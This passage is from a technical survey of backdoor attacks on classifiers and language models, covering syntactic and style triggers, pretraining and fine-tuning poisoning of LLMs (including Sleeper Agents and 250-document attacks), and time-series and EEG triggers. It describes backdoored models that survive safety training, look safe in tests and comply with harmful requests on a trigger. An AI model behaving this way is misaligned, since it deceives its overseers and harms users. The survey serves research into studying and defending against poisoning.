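The traffic-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues transferred to Swedish signs worked much less well after retraining than Kurita and colleagues' text backdoor, even though Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers and Kurita and colleagues retrained every weight. The tasks and networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the type of data probably contributes to the gap. A rare token has its own embedding, which other text doesn't use. An image patch goes through the same filters as the rest of the picture, so retraining on clean pictures can change how the network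 responds to the patch.

### Sentence structure

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) changed the grammar of the sentence instead of inserting anything. The trigger was a sentence template: a subordinate clause, a comma, the subject and the verb phrase, in that order. The soup review can be made to fit it with almost the same words: "While we waited for spoons, the soup went cold." A neural network that paraphrases sentences into a chosen structure produced the triggered versions.

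Nobody would find this structure strange in English generally, but only 0.01% of the SST-2 training sentences had it, which is about one sentence in the whole set. Qi and colleagues picked it for that reason. They also tried five more common templates, and ASR on the validation set fell steadily as the template became more frequent:

| Share of clean training sentences with the template (%) | ASR (%) |
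|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.94 |
| 0.02 | 95.80 |
| 1.40 | 95.37 |
| 5.60 | 95.01 |
| 17.20 | 94.23 |
| 32.16 | 88.90 |

As expected, a common sentence structure worked less well as a trigger, but the effect was surprisingly small. A third of all clean sentences share the structure, yet it still worked nearly nine times out of ten. The model may also have learned to recognise other traces of the paraphrasing program, such as the words it uses most often.

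On the SST-2 test set, the rarest template had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.18% against BERT when 20% of the training sentences were poisoned. The poisoned model's clean accuracy was 90.93%, compared with 92.20% for an untampered model. Inserted words and inserted sentences both reached an ASR of 100% in the same experiment.

The gap widened when the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model again on clean SST-2 data. Inserted words kept an ASR of 99.89%, while the structural trigger fell to 91.53%. Qi and colleagues suggest that BERT represents sentiment and syntax partly in the same place, so more training on sentiment damages what it learned about syntax. That would fit the explanation based on embeddings, since a grammatical structure has no embedding of its own. But the weakness isn't general, since the structural trigger stayed above 99% after clean fine-tuning on datasets of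 offensive posts and news articles.

They also argue that more capable models may be easier to attack in this way because they are better at learning abstract features. To test this, they measured how well a small classifier could use each model's internal representations to recognise paraphrased sentences. Its accuracy was 78.4% for an LSTM, 96.58% for BERT immediately after poisoning and 93.23% for BERT after clean fine-tuning. They describe these figures as proportional to ASR, but the LSTM had the lowest accuracy and still had a higher ASR (93.08%) than the fine-tuned BERT (91.53%). Even if the order had matched, a comparison of only three models would be weak evidence for the claim.

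The structural trigger is harder for people to notice than inserted words or sentences. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asked people to pick out the ones a machine had altered. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of altered sentences that people found with the share of flagged sentences that were altered. The score was 86.77 for inserted sentences, 72.50 for inserted words and 9.90 for the structural trigger. Flagging a fifth of the sentences at random would score about 20, so people couldn't detect the structural trigger. Some of the paraphrases are still awkward, such as "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter."

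### Writing style

A style is even harder to point to, because no single word or clause carries it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. An exaggerated biblical version of the review might be "And lo, the soup waxed cold, while we tarried for spoons." Their program's output was usually milder, with an occasional phrase such as "a mighty work of the lord."

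They chose the style by testing how easily BERT could tell rewritten sentences from originals. BERT was correct 94.69% of the time for the biblical style and 78.43% for the tweet style. As triggers, the biblical style had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.70%, the tweet style 72.30%, and the other three styles about 92%. Again, the trigger that differs most from the clean data works best.

These figures come from an attacker who has some control over training and also trains the model to label each sentence as rewritten or original. An attacker who can only poison data could not add that task, but the biblical style still reached 92.16% without it. Clean accuracy fell from 91.71% to 88.58%, a larger drop than with the other designs.

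*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) warns that style transfer may change the true label of a sentence. If it turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that calls the review positive is right, but the experiment records a successful attack. The same could happen with paraphrases that change the sentence's structure, but not with an inserted "cf".

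The table brings together one result for each design. All the models are BERT except the LSTM in the first row.

| Trigger | Attacker's access | Dataset | Clean accuracy, untampered model (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored model (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | Data poisoning | IMDB | 84.50 | 84.37 | 95.47 |
| Rare token | Training control before fine-tuning | SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 100 |
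| Sentence structure | Data poisoning | SST-2 | 92.20 | 90.93 | 98.18 |
| Biblical style | Training control | SST-2 | 91.71 | 88.58 | 94.70 |

The inserted sentence looks weaker than the structural trigger here only because Dai and Chen poisoned 1% of the data and attacked an older kind of model. Against BERT on SST-2, an inserted sentence reached an ASR of 100% in both *Hidden Killer* and *Mind the Style of Text!*. Compared with that, hiding the trigger in grammar lowers ASR by about two points, and hiding it in style lowers it by about five. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that attackers who use style face the trade-off again when they choose one, because a distinctive style such as the Bible's is more effective but easier to spot as an outlier. With many styles available, an attacker can look for a compromise.

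These designs are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a new defence against attacks that use rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* template.

### Backdoors in models that write

A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, but a backdoored generative language model can produce a particular passage or behave differently, for instance by complying with requests it would normally refuse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that made models mention content of the attacker's choosing and made a code search tool return programs with security holes. Other attacks put the backdoor in a reward model, which scores a language model's replies during training, and the language model then acquired the backdoor. An attacker can also plant a few poisoned entries in a database that the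 model searches before answering, without changing the model itself.

The training data also take a different form. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

over a huge collection of documents. There are no separate labels. A poisoned document contains the trigger followed by the text that the attacker wants, and the model learns the second part as a continuation of the first. The idea of a clean-label attack therefore has no clear meaning in pretraining. In this respect, pretraining resembles forecasting. Labels of a sort come back when developers fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and replies.

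Training after pretraining is supposed to make a language model helpful and safe, so the danger of a backdoor depends on whether it survives that training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to act normally until a trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful aim. They then put the models through standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

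Nguyen and Tran deliberately trained image classifiers to ignore inexact triggers, so that only the exact trigger would activate the backdoor. A defender who hasn't found a language model's trigger may accidentally do the same by training the model to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger.

The experiments in *Sleeper Agents* provide less evidence about poisoned web data because the researchers did not plant the backdoors during pretraining. They assumed that an attacker or a developer's mistake could influence the model far more than someone who posts text online could.

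### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Someone who posts text online can control only a tiny part of a pretraining dataset. Until recently, researchers described that part as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack required a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

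Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from organisations including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

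The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, of what the model wrote with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, they took this as a sign that the attack had worked.

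With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The figure for the largest model is around 600 times less than the 0.1% in the earlier work. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

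Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity may also matter. If the trigger string never occurs in clean documents, then $f = 0$ in the earlier formula, and more clean text doesn't weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. On this account, a phrase that people actually use would need more poisoned documents in a larger dataset, but the experiments don't test this.

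They tested a second behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. For this, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model rarely switched language in response to a similar but incorrect trigger. When poisoned examples were packed densely into each batch, the attack required more of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

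### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Their backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

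In this experiment, the researchers increased only the harmless instructions in the clean data a hundredfold. They kept the number of harmful requests answered with refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that unrelated data don't dilute a backdoor, but it leaves open whether a much larger number of refusals would. A developer who cares about safety might well include that many.

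A small number of poisoned examples has also been enough in other fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

### How far the results extend

Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining the German-switching models on clean text, ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about why the rate varied.

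Other evidence on whether backdoors survive further training appears mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish outlasted both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In *Sleeper Agents*, larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but those backdoors were added after pretraining.

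The behaviours tested, such as writing gibberish or changing language, were also easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 documents to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

Getting 250 documents into a dataset seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a newer finding by Graf and colleagues (2026) that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

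The same paper cites a finding by Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) that may matter more to defenders: the trigger need not appear explicitly in the training data, so a defender who searches the data for it could find nothing. In an earlier version of that work, described by Souly and colleagues, the attacker used gradients to craft training text that taught a model how to respond to a prompt it had never seen. Gradients can therefore help a text attacker who is free to write odd-looking documents.

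*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning looked only at what chatbots write. An agent's backdoor would have to survive all the training that teaches the model to use tools, and then cause a real action. Attackers with access to later stages have already caused such actions by poisoning an agent's fine-tuning data or the memory it consults, and in one case the agent leaked stored user data. The paper lists Souly and colleagues among those who have shown that pretraining backdoors survive later training, but they write that they did not test this. Of the work described here, only the experiments by Zhang and colleagues directly support the claim.

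## Triggers in time series classification

An attacker can adapt most image triggers to time series. A patch becomes a short run of altered readings, and a blended picture becomes a faint wave added to the whole recording. Several research groups report that classifiers learn such triggers less readily from time series than from images. The groups disagree about why, and some of their results suggest that simple triggers can still work well.

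### Image triggers applied to series

Jiang and colleagues tested three triggers modelled on image attacks. They used 13 public datasets, eight with a single channel and five with several. The data included heart traces, gestures and earthquake sensor readings. On each dataset they trained two convolutional networks (a TCN and a ResNet) and an LSTM, for 39 experiments per trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training series and gave all the poisoned series the same target label.

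The first trigger is the nearest equivalent of the BadNets patch. It overwrites the first 5% of the readings with the series' highest and lowest values in alternation. The second uses the same values to cover peaks or troughs wherever they occur. The third imitates the hum that mains electricity leaves in heart recordings. It repeats a short noise pattern over the whole series, at 10% of the difference between the series' highest and lowest values.

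The segment at the start of the series had an attack success rate (ASR) between 42.5% and 62.4%, far below what BadNets achieved on handwritten digits, and covering the peaks was only slightly more successful. The mains noise had an ASR between 64.3% and 80.6%, even though it could change each reading by much less. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a good trigger should change the whole series smoothly, and suspect that sudden jumps are hard to distinguish from the peaks and troughs already in a series.

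### Training a generator and a classifier together

Their own attack, TSBA (Time Series Backdoor Attack), uses a generator $g$ to compute each trigger, like the input-aware attack on images:

$$G(x) = x + \mathrm{clip}_\xi\big(g(x)\big), \qquad \xi = 0.1\,(\max x - \min x)$$

The clipping cuts the trigger off at $\pm\xi$, so no reading moves by more than 10% of the amplitude.

The attacker first trains the classifier alone for 20 passes over clean data, because a generator can't learn much from an untrained classifier. Then the two networks train in turn. The generator adjusts its triggers so that the classifier gives more of the triggered series the target label. The attacker adds the new triggers to the chosen 10% of the series and trains the classifier on these together with the clean data. The generator then adjusts its triggers to the updated classifier, so the poisoned examples keep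 changing during training, whereas most image attackers prepare theirs beforehand.

The published training procedure for TSBA trains both the generator and the classifier towards the attacker's goal, and only the 10% cap keeps a triggered series close to the original. Jiang and colleagues describe TSBA as an application of generative adversarial networks, but the procedure lacks the opposing network that these use to tell generated data from real data.

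TSBA was tested with two kinds of attacker. The first controls training and gives the victim the classifier that was trained alongside the generator. The second can only poison data, and uses the finished generator to add triggers to 10% of the training series. The victim then trains a new classifier on the poisoned dataset. The table gives averages over the 39 experiments.

| Trigger | Mean ASR (%) | Range of ASR (%) | Mean fall in clean accuracy (points) |
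|---|---|---|---|
| Segment at the start | 52.2 | 42.5–62.4 | 6.0 |
| Covered peaks or troughs | 53.9 | 44.2–62.0 | 8.5 |
| Mains noise | 74.0 | 64.3–80.6 | 5.4 |
| TSBA, data poisoning | 81.6 | 69.4–94.0 | 4.9 |
| TSBA, training control | 99.1 | 94.5–100 | 2.4 |

When the attacker doesn't control training, TSBA's ASR falls by more than 17 points, probably because the victim's classifier hasn't adapted to the generator. That leaves it only about eight points above mains noise, which needs no generator. The noise did better than TSBA in two experiments, by less than a point each time, both on KickvsPunch, a dataset of only 26 recordings. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless write that TSBA beats the noise in every experiment, even with data poisoning alone.

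Clean accuracy also fell twice as much as with training control. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the victim's training set doesn't contain clean copies of the poisoned series. Gu and colleagues had left the clean originals in their training set.

An attacker would normally have to train a new generator for each kind of data. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues also trained a universal generator on ten other single-channel datasets. They used it to poison all 13 original datasets, applying it to each channel separately where there were several. ASR was at most four points lower than with a generator trained on the dataset itself, and clean accuracy was usually higher. An attacker may therefore not need any data from the victim's field to build a working generator.

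### Searching for a trigger

In *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented TimeTrojan, which searches for a trigger instead of training a network to produce one. They first analysed what makes a backdoor effective on time series and drew up principles for designing triggers. They then framed trigger design as an optimisation problem with several objectives and constraints, and solved it with an iterative algorithm. In tests on six classifiers and six datasets, the attack success rate was 100% in most cases, and accuracy on clean data didn't suffer.

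One version of TimeTrojan uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate solutions and combines and randomly alters the better ones over many rounds. It doesn't need gradients, but it is slow because it has to run the classifier on a large number of candidates.

### Matching a trigger to the classifier's frequencies

Some of the same researchers later proposed a faster attack, FreqBack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, start from the observation that networks react more strongly to some frequencies than to others. A trigger made of frequencies that a network barely responds to should be hard for it to learn. The attacker has training control and proceeds as follows:

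1. Take a wave $U_k$ that contains a single frequency $k$ and add a small amount $\lambda$ of it to one channel of every training series $x$.
2. Record how much the classifier's loss rises on average:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\lambda U_k),\,y\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

3. Repeat this for every frequency and channel. The values of $S_k$ form a heatmap of the classifier's sensitivity.
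4. Compute a trigger for each series. Its frequency spectrum $p$ is the one that minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)),\,y_t\big) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \|S_c - p_c\|^2 + \beta\Big(\|p\|^2 + \|\mathcal{F}^{-1}(p)\|^2\Big)$$

5. Train the classifier further on clean and triggered series, then start again with the updated classifier.

In the fourth step, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a spectrum back into a series, and $S_c$ and $p_c$ are the heatmap and spectrum for channel $c$. The first term moves the series towards the target label. The second term moves the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap, so that most of the trigger's strength is in frequencies that matter to the classifier. The third term keeps the trigger small.

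Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on eight datasets and five classifiers. BiRNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time. CNN and TCN are convolutional, and DynamicConv combines convolution with self-attention. The heatmaps showed that the recurrent networks were more sensitive to low frequencies, while the CNN and DynamicConv were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

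The main test was harder than usual because each triggered series was randomly assigned its own target label. TSBA's ASR fell below 50% on seven of the eight datasets in this test. Every attack had three rounds of training, with triggers in half of the training data. The static trigger replaced 15 time steps with random noise, using a different segment for each target label. The table also includes PGD, which computes a trigger for each series through repeated small gradient steps towards the target label. All figures are averages over the five classifiers.

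| Dataset | Clean accuracy, untampered (%) | Clean accuracy, FreqBack (%) | ASR, static (%) | ASR, PGD (%) | ASR, FreqBack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 83.8 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Climate | 93.3 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 96.3 |
| Stock | 39.8 | 36.5 | 56.3 | 88.8 | 98.2 |
| ElectricDevices | 68.7 | 66.9 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 98.6 |
| Epilepsy | 94.9 | 93.5 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |
| RacketSports | 84.6 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 93.1 |
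| UWave | 78.6 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 62.0 | 91.1 |
| Eye | 96.0 | 94.5 | 85.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

FreqBack had the highest average attack success rate on every dataset. Huang and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 3%, but it fell by 3.3 points on Stock, where the untampered classifiers were barely better than guessing among three classes.

Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. At test time, FreqBack again uses the classifier's gradients to find a change that produces the target label, as an evasion attacker does with an untampered model. The main results don't include FreqBack's triggers on untampered classifiers, so it isn't clear how much the poisoned training adds. The same uncertainty applies to PGD, which began as a method for making adversarial examples.

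Huang and colleagues also timed how long each attack took to generate triggers for a whole training set, with BiRNN as the classifier:

| Dataset | TSBA (seconds) | TimeTrojan (seconds) | FreqBack (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 19.4 | 7,690.8 | 3.5 |
| Epilepsy | 13.2 | 44,233.2 | 12.2 |
| UWave | 28.2 | 123,027.5 | 18.9 |

TimeTrojan needed 34 hours for the 352 series in UWave, partly because it handled them one after another. FreqBack was about 2,200 to 6,500 times faster, but it wasn't clearly more effective. Huang and colleagues compared ASR on three small datasets. TimeTrojan was ahead on Climate (100% against 96.3%) and RacketSports (95.7% against 93.1%), and FreqBack was ahead on Epilepsy (94.2% against 89.5%). FreqBack kept clean accuracy two to six points higher on all three. Its speed advantage over TSBA was small, at only a second on Epilepsy.

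### Why static triggers fail

Jiang and colleagues argue that fixed patterns are ineffective and easy to notice because time series are small and their neighbouring values depend on each other. Huang and colleagues found that static triggers, PGD and TSBA all had much of their strength in middle or high frequencies, while BiRNN responded mostly to low ones. They call this mismatch the root cause of the poor results.

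Both explanations predict which classifiers and datasets should resist a static trigger. The next table gives Huang and colleagues' ASR for the static trigger on each classifier and dataset, with the datasets in order of size. "Values per series" is the number of time steps multiplied by the number of channels.

| Dataset | Values per series | BiRNN (%) | LSTM (%) | CNN (%) | TCN (%) | DynamicConv (%) |
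|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 96 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 39.0 |
| RacketSports | 180 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 32.8 | 96.7 | 59.0 |
| Synthetic | 200 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 34.7 | 99.7 | 48.3 |
| Climate | 200 | 57.5 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Stock | 200 | 87.5 | 26.3 | 43.8 | 92.5 | 31.3 |
| Epilepsy | 618 | 47.3 | 43.6 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 27.3 |
| UWave | 945 | 28.4 | 15.9 | 98.9 | 56.8 | 23.9 |
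| Eye | 2,800 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues illustrate how badly static triggers perform by reporting an ASR of 66.0% and an accuracy of 34.7% for the CNN on Synthetic. They swapped the two figures; their results list an accuracy of 66.0% and an ASR of 34.7%.

The static trigger's ASR did not rise with the number of values in a series, as it should if small series were the problem. Its average ASR was highest on ElectricDevices, which has the smallest series, and lowest on UWave, which has the second largest. The comparison isn't clean, because 15 steps cover a bigger share of a short series and ElectricDevices has by far the most training data. Comparing classifiers on one dataset avoids both problems. On UWave, ASR was 98.9% for the CNN and 15.9% for the LSTM with the same data and the same kind of trigger, so the shape of the data can't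 explain the LSTM's resistance.

Jiang and colleagues' results don't fit their explanation well either. A recording in KickvsPunch has 62 channels and at least 274 steps, or about 17,000 values, more than five times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet the segment at the start had an ASR of only about 54%. This might be because the dataset was so small that it contained at most three poisoned recordings, but ASR was even lower, at about 47%, on ElectricDevices, which contained hundreds. The number of available values also matters less for a patch than for a pattern spread over the whole input, since Gu and colleagues needed only one pixel out of 784.

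The frequency explanation fits the results better on some datasets than on others. A trigger in the middle frequencies should work on the CNN and fail on recurrent networks, which is roughly what happened on UWave and Epilepsy. On RacketSports and Synthetic, the order was reversed. DynamicConv should also have been vulnerable because it responds to middle and high frequencies, but it had the lowest average of the five (50.2%). The recurrent design itself can't explain the low scores either, since BiRNN reached 97.8% on ElectricDevices, and the LSTM went from 98.5% there to 15.9% on UWave. Huang and colleagues could reply that each heatmap belongs to one classifier and one dataset, so predictions based on broad families of networks are too coarse.

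The ablation study of FreqBack is more direct evidence. Without the term that pulls the trigger towards the heatmap, ASR averaged over the classifiers was still at least 88% on all seven datasets. Putting the term back raised ASR by 2.9 points at most and lowered it on three of the seven, for an average gain of 0.6 points. This doesn't prove that frequency is irrelevant, because the gradient may find the sensitive frequencies without the heatmap. But versions that could change only low or only high frequencies lost no more than four points on any dataset. The wrong frequencies seem unlikely to be the root cause if an attacker can restrict a trigger to one end of the spectrum while losing so few points.

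FreqBack's advantage over PGD must then come mostly from something else. PGD couldn't change a reading by more than 0.3, while FreqBack penalises large triggers but sets no fixed limit. FreqBack also adjusts waves that run through the whole series, which fits Jiang and colleagues' advice to spread the change out.

Static triggers may be weak partly because classifiers overfit to the training series. On RacketSports, which has 242 training series, the static trigger's ASR was 90.9% on the training data and 71.5% on the test data. Clean accuracy dropped similarly, from 94.3% to 74.8%. FreqBack's ASR fell by only about three percentage points.

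The strength of the attack also matters. On ElectricDevices, Jiang and colleagues' segment had an ASR of 46.5% against an LSTM, while Huang and colleagues' had an ASR of 98.5%. Jiang and colleagues altered about five readings per series in a tenth of the training data, whereas Huang and colleagues altered 15 per series in half of it. The evidence supports the claim that static triggers are unreliable on time series, but not that they can't work.

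### A backdoor without the training data

In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking of the same kinds of trigger. Their attacker obtains a trained classifier, for instance from an online repository, and can change its weights but knows nothing about its training data. Kurita and colleagues' attacker also changes published weights, but can use reviews similar to the victim's.

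TrojanTime makes up for the missing data with any unrelated collection of series, stretched or shortened to the right length. Used as they are, these series tend to fall into only a few of the classifier's classes. The attacker therefore takes each series in turn and, for every class, changes it by gradient steps until the classifier assigns it to that class. The results needn't look like real data, because they only have to cover all the classes. The attacker records the scores $s$ that the original classifier gives each altered series $x$, and then trains the classifier to minimise

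$$\|f_\theta(x) - s\|^2 + \lambda\, \ell\big(f_\theta(G(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

The first term makes the classifier keep its old scores on clean inputs, and the second adds the backdoor. The attacker also freezes the classifier's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages from the original training data. Otherwise those averages would shift towards the made-up series.

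Dong and colleagues tested four networks on eight datasets, using Jiang and colleagues' trigger settings. Before the attack, the average clean accuracy was 81.8%.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed segment | 73.9 | 86.3 |
| Random segment | 67.0 | 90.3 |
| Mains noise, wavelength 5 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Mains noise, wavelength 10 | 63.5 | 66.9 |
| Mains noise, wavelength 20 | 63.8 | 66.0 |

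Here the segments beat the mains noise by about 20 points, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments the noise won by about the same margin. Dong and colleagues also explain their result by frequency, arguing that replacing part of a series changes its spectrum a great deal, while adding a simple wave hardly changes it. They point out that the noise with the shortest wavelength had the highest ASR of the three kinds, but a difference of 1.3 points is weak support. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with that of Huang and colleagues, who use frequency to explain why segments do badly.

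Some of the high ASRs are misleading. MACNN, one of the four networks, had an ASR of 100% on the TwoPatterns dataset, but its clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9%. These figures were the same for all five triggers. The network most likely gave almost every input the target label, with or without a trigger. The same seems to have happened on Haptics. These cases raise the average ASR without showing that a backdoor exists, but they raise it equally for every trigger, so they can't explain the ranking.

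The attack worked best on heart traces. With a fixed segment, the InceptionTime network reached an ASR of 100% on ECG5000, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. Without the frozen layers, ASR dropped to 19.6%. On other datasets, the extra steps could do harm. On Coffee, which has few training series, an LSTM-based network had a clean accuracy of 46.4% after the full attack. When Dong and colleagues used the unrelated series without altering them, clean accuracy stayed at 100% and ASR was still 92.3%.

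### Pulses in brain recordings

TSBA and FreqBack are hard to use against a live signal because both need the whole series to compute a trigger, and by then it is too late to inject one. A static trigger avoids this problem if it doesn't have to start at an exact time.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, designed such a trigger for electroencephalograms, or EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brain-computer interfaces classify these signals so that people can steer a wheelchair or spell out words without moving. The trigger is a train of short pulses:

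$$\nu(t) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \phi \le (t \bmod \tau) < \phi + d\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the pulse height, $\tau$ the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, $d$ the fraction of that time the pulse is on, and $\phi$ a delay. Meng and colleagues mostly used $\tau = 0.2$ seconds and $d = 10\%$, which gives a 20-millisecond pulse five times a second. They chose pulses because such interference is common in EEG recordings and an attacker could add it during recording.

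Meng and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets, each with two classes. The poisoned recordings all came from one person, and there were about a tenth as many of them as clean training recordings. The test recordings came from people who weren't in the training data. They counted ASR only on recordings that didn't already belong to the target class, and also measured it on classifiers without a backdoor. The main results from Jiang and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues don't include a comparison with such classifiers. The table gives the results for pulses of medium height. EEGNet is a small convolutional network, and the other classifiers apply logistic regression to filtered signals.

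| Task | Classifier | ASR, untampered (%) | ASR, backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a speller's mistakes | EEGNet | 5.2 | 76.8 |
| Noticing a speller's mistakes | Logistic regression | 6.0 | 87.1 |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 2.3 | 56.3 |
| Imagined movement | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 20.3 |
| Noticing a target image | EEGNet | 0.7 | 97.6 |
| Noticing a target image | Logistic regression | 6.6 | 99.0 |

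The pulses seldom cause an untampered classifier to make errors, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoned training. The backdoor barely changed EEGNet's clean accuracy, which was only 62% to 67% to begin with. On imagined movement, logistic regression's accuracy was little above 50% even without poisoning.

An attacker can't tell exactly when an interface will start recording a new signal. Meng and colleagues therefore gave each poisoned recording a different random delay $\phi$, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the pulses whenever they began. ASR remained far above that of untampered classifiers. Poisoned recordings equal to 1% of the training set gave an ASR of 80% on the target-image task, while the other two tasks required 6% to reach 60%. The attack also worked when the pulses differed in height from those used in training.

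*Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024; a different Jiang from the one behind TSBA) applies the same pulses to interfaces that learn from earlier users' recordings so that new users don't need a long calibration session. The attacker poisons a public collection of such recordings and waits for someone to download it. The attack also selects which recordings to poison, for instance those that a surrogate model classifies most confidently, because a trigger that can overturn a confident decision should also overturn a doubtful one. In tests on four datasets and three networks, careful selection gave a higher ASR than random selection at the same poisoning rate.

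The pulses show that a static trigger can work on time series, but they don't settle the dispute about why other static triggers fail. They recur throughout the recording, in line with Jiang and colleagues' advice, but EEG recordings are also large, so either property could explain why the pulses work. A recording in the speller dataset has 56 channels and about 9,300 values.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, a 2021 review, called the pulse attack the most practical one on brain-computer interfaces to date. The attacker doesn't have to see the signal in advance, tailor the trigger to a recording or a channel, or know when the recording starts. However, Meng and colleagues used existing public recordings, so their experiments show that classifiers respond to the pulses but not how easily someone could inject them into a live recording.

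## Triggers and target patterns in forecasting

The pulses that Meng and colleagues added to brain recordings only had to change a label. An attacker who targets a forecasting model has to train it to predict a whole curve, called the target pattern. The attacker has to put this pattern in the series itself, by overwriting a few readings with the trigger and the readings right after them with the pattern.

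Lin and colleagues set out how to do this in their attack, BackTime. Let the trigger last $k$ steps and the target pattern $m$ steps, and let the pattern begin at time $t$. In each attacked channel $c$, take the last reading before the trigger, $b_c = X[t-k-1,\,c]$, and set

$$X[t-k:t,\;c] = b_c + g_c, \qquad X[t:t+m,\;c] = b_c + p_c$$

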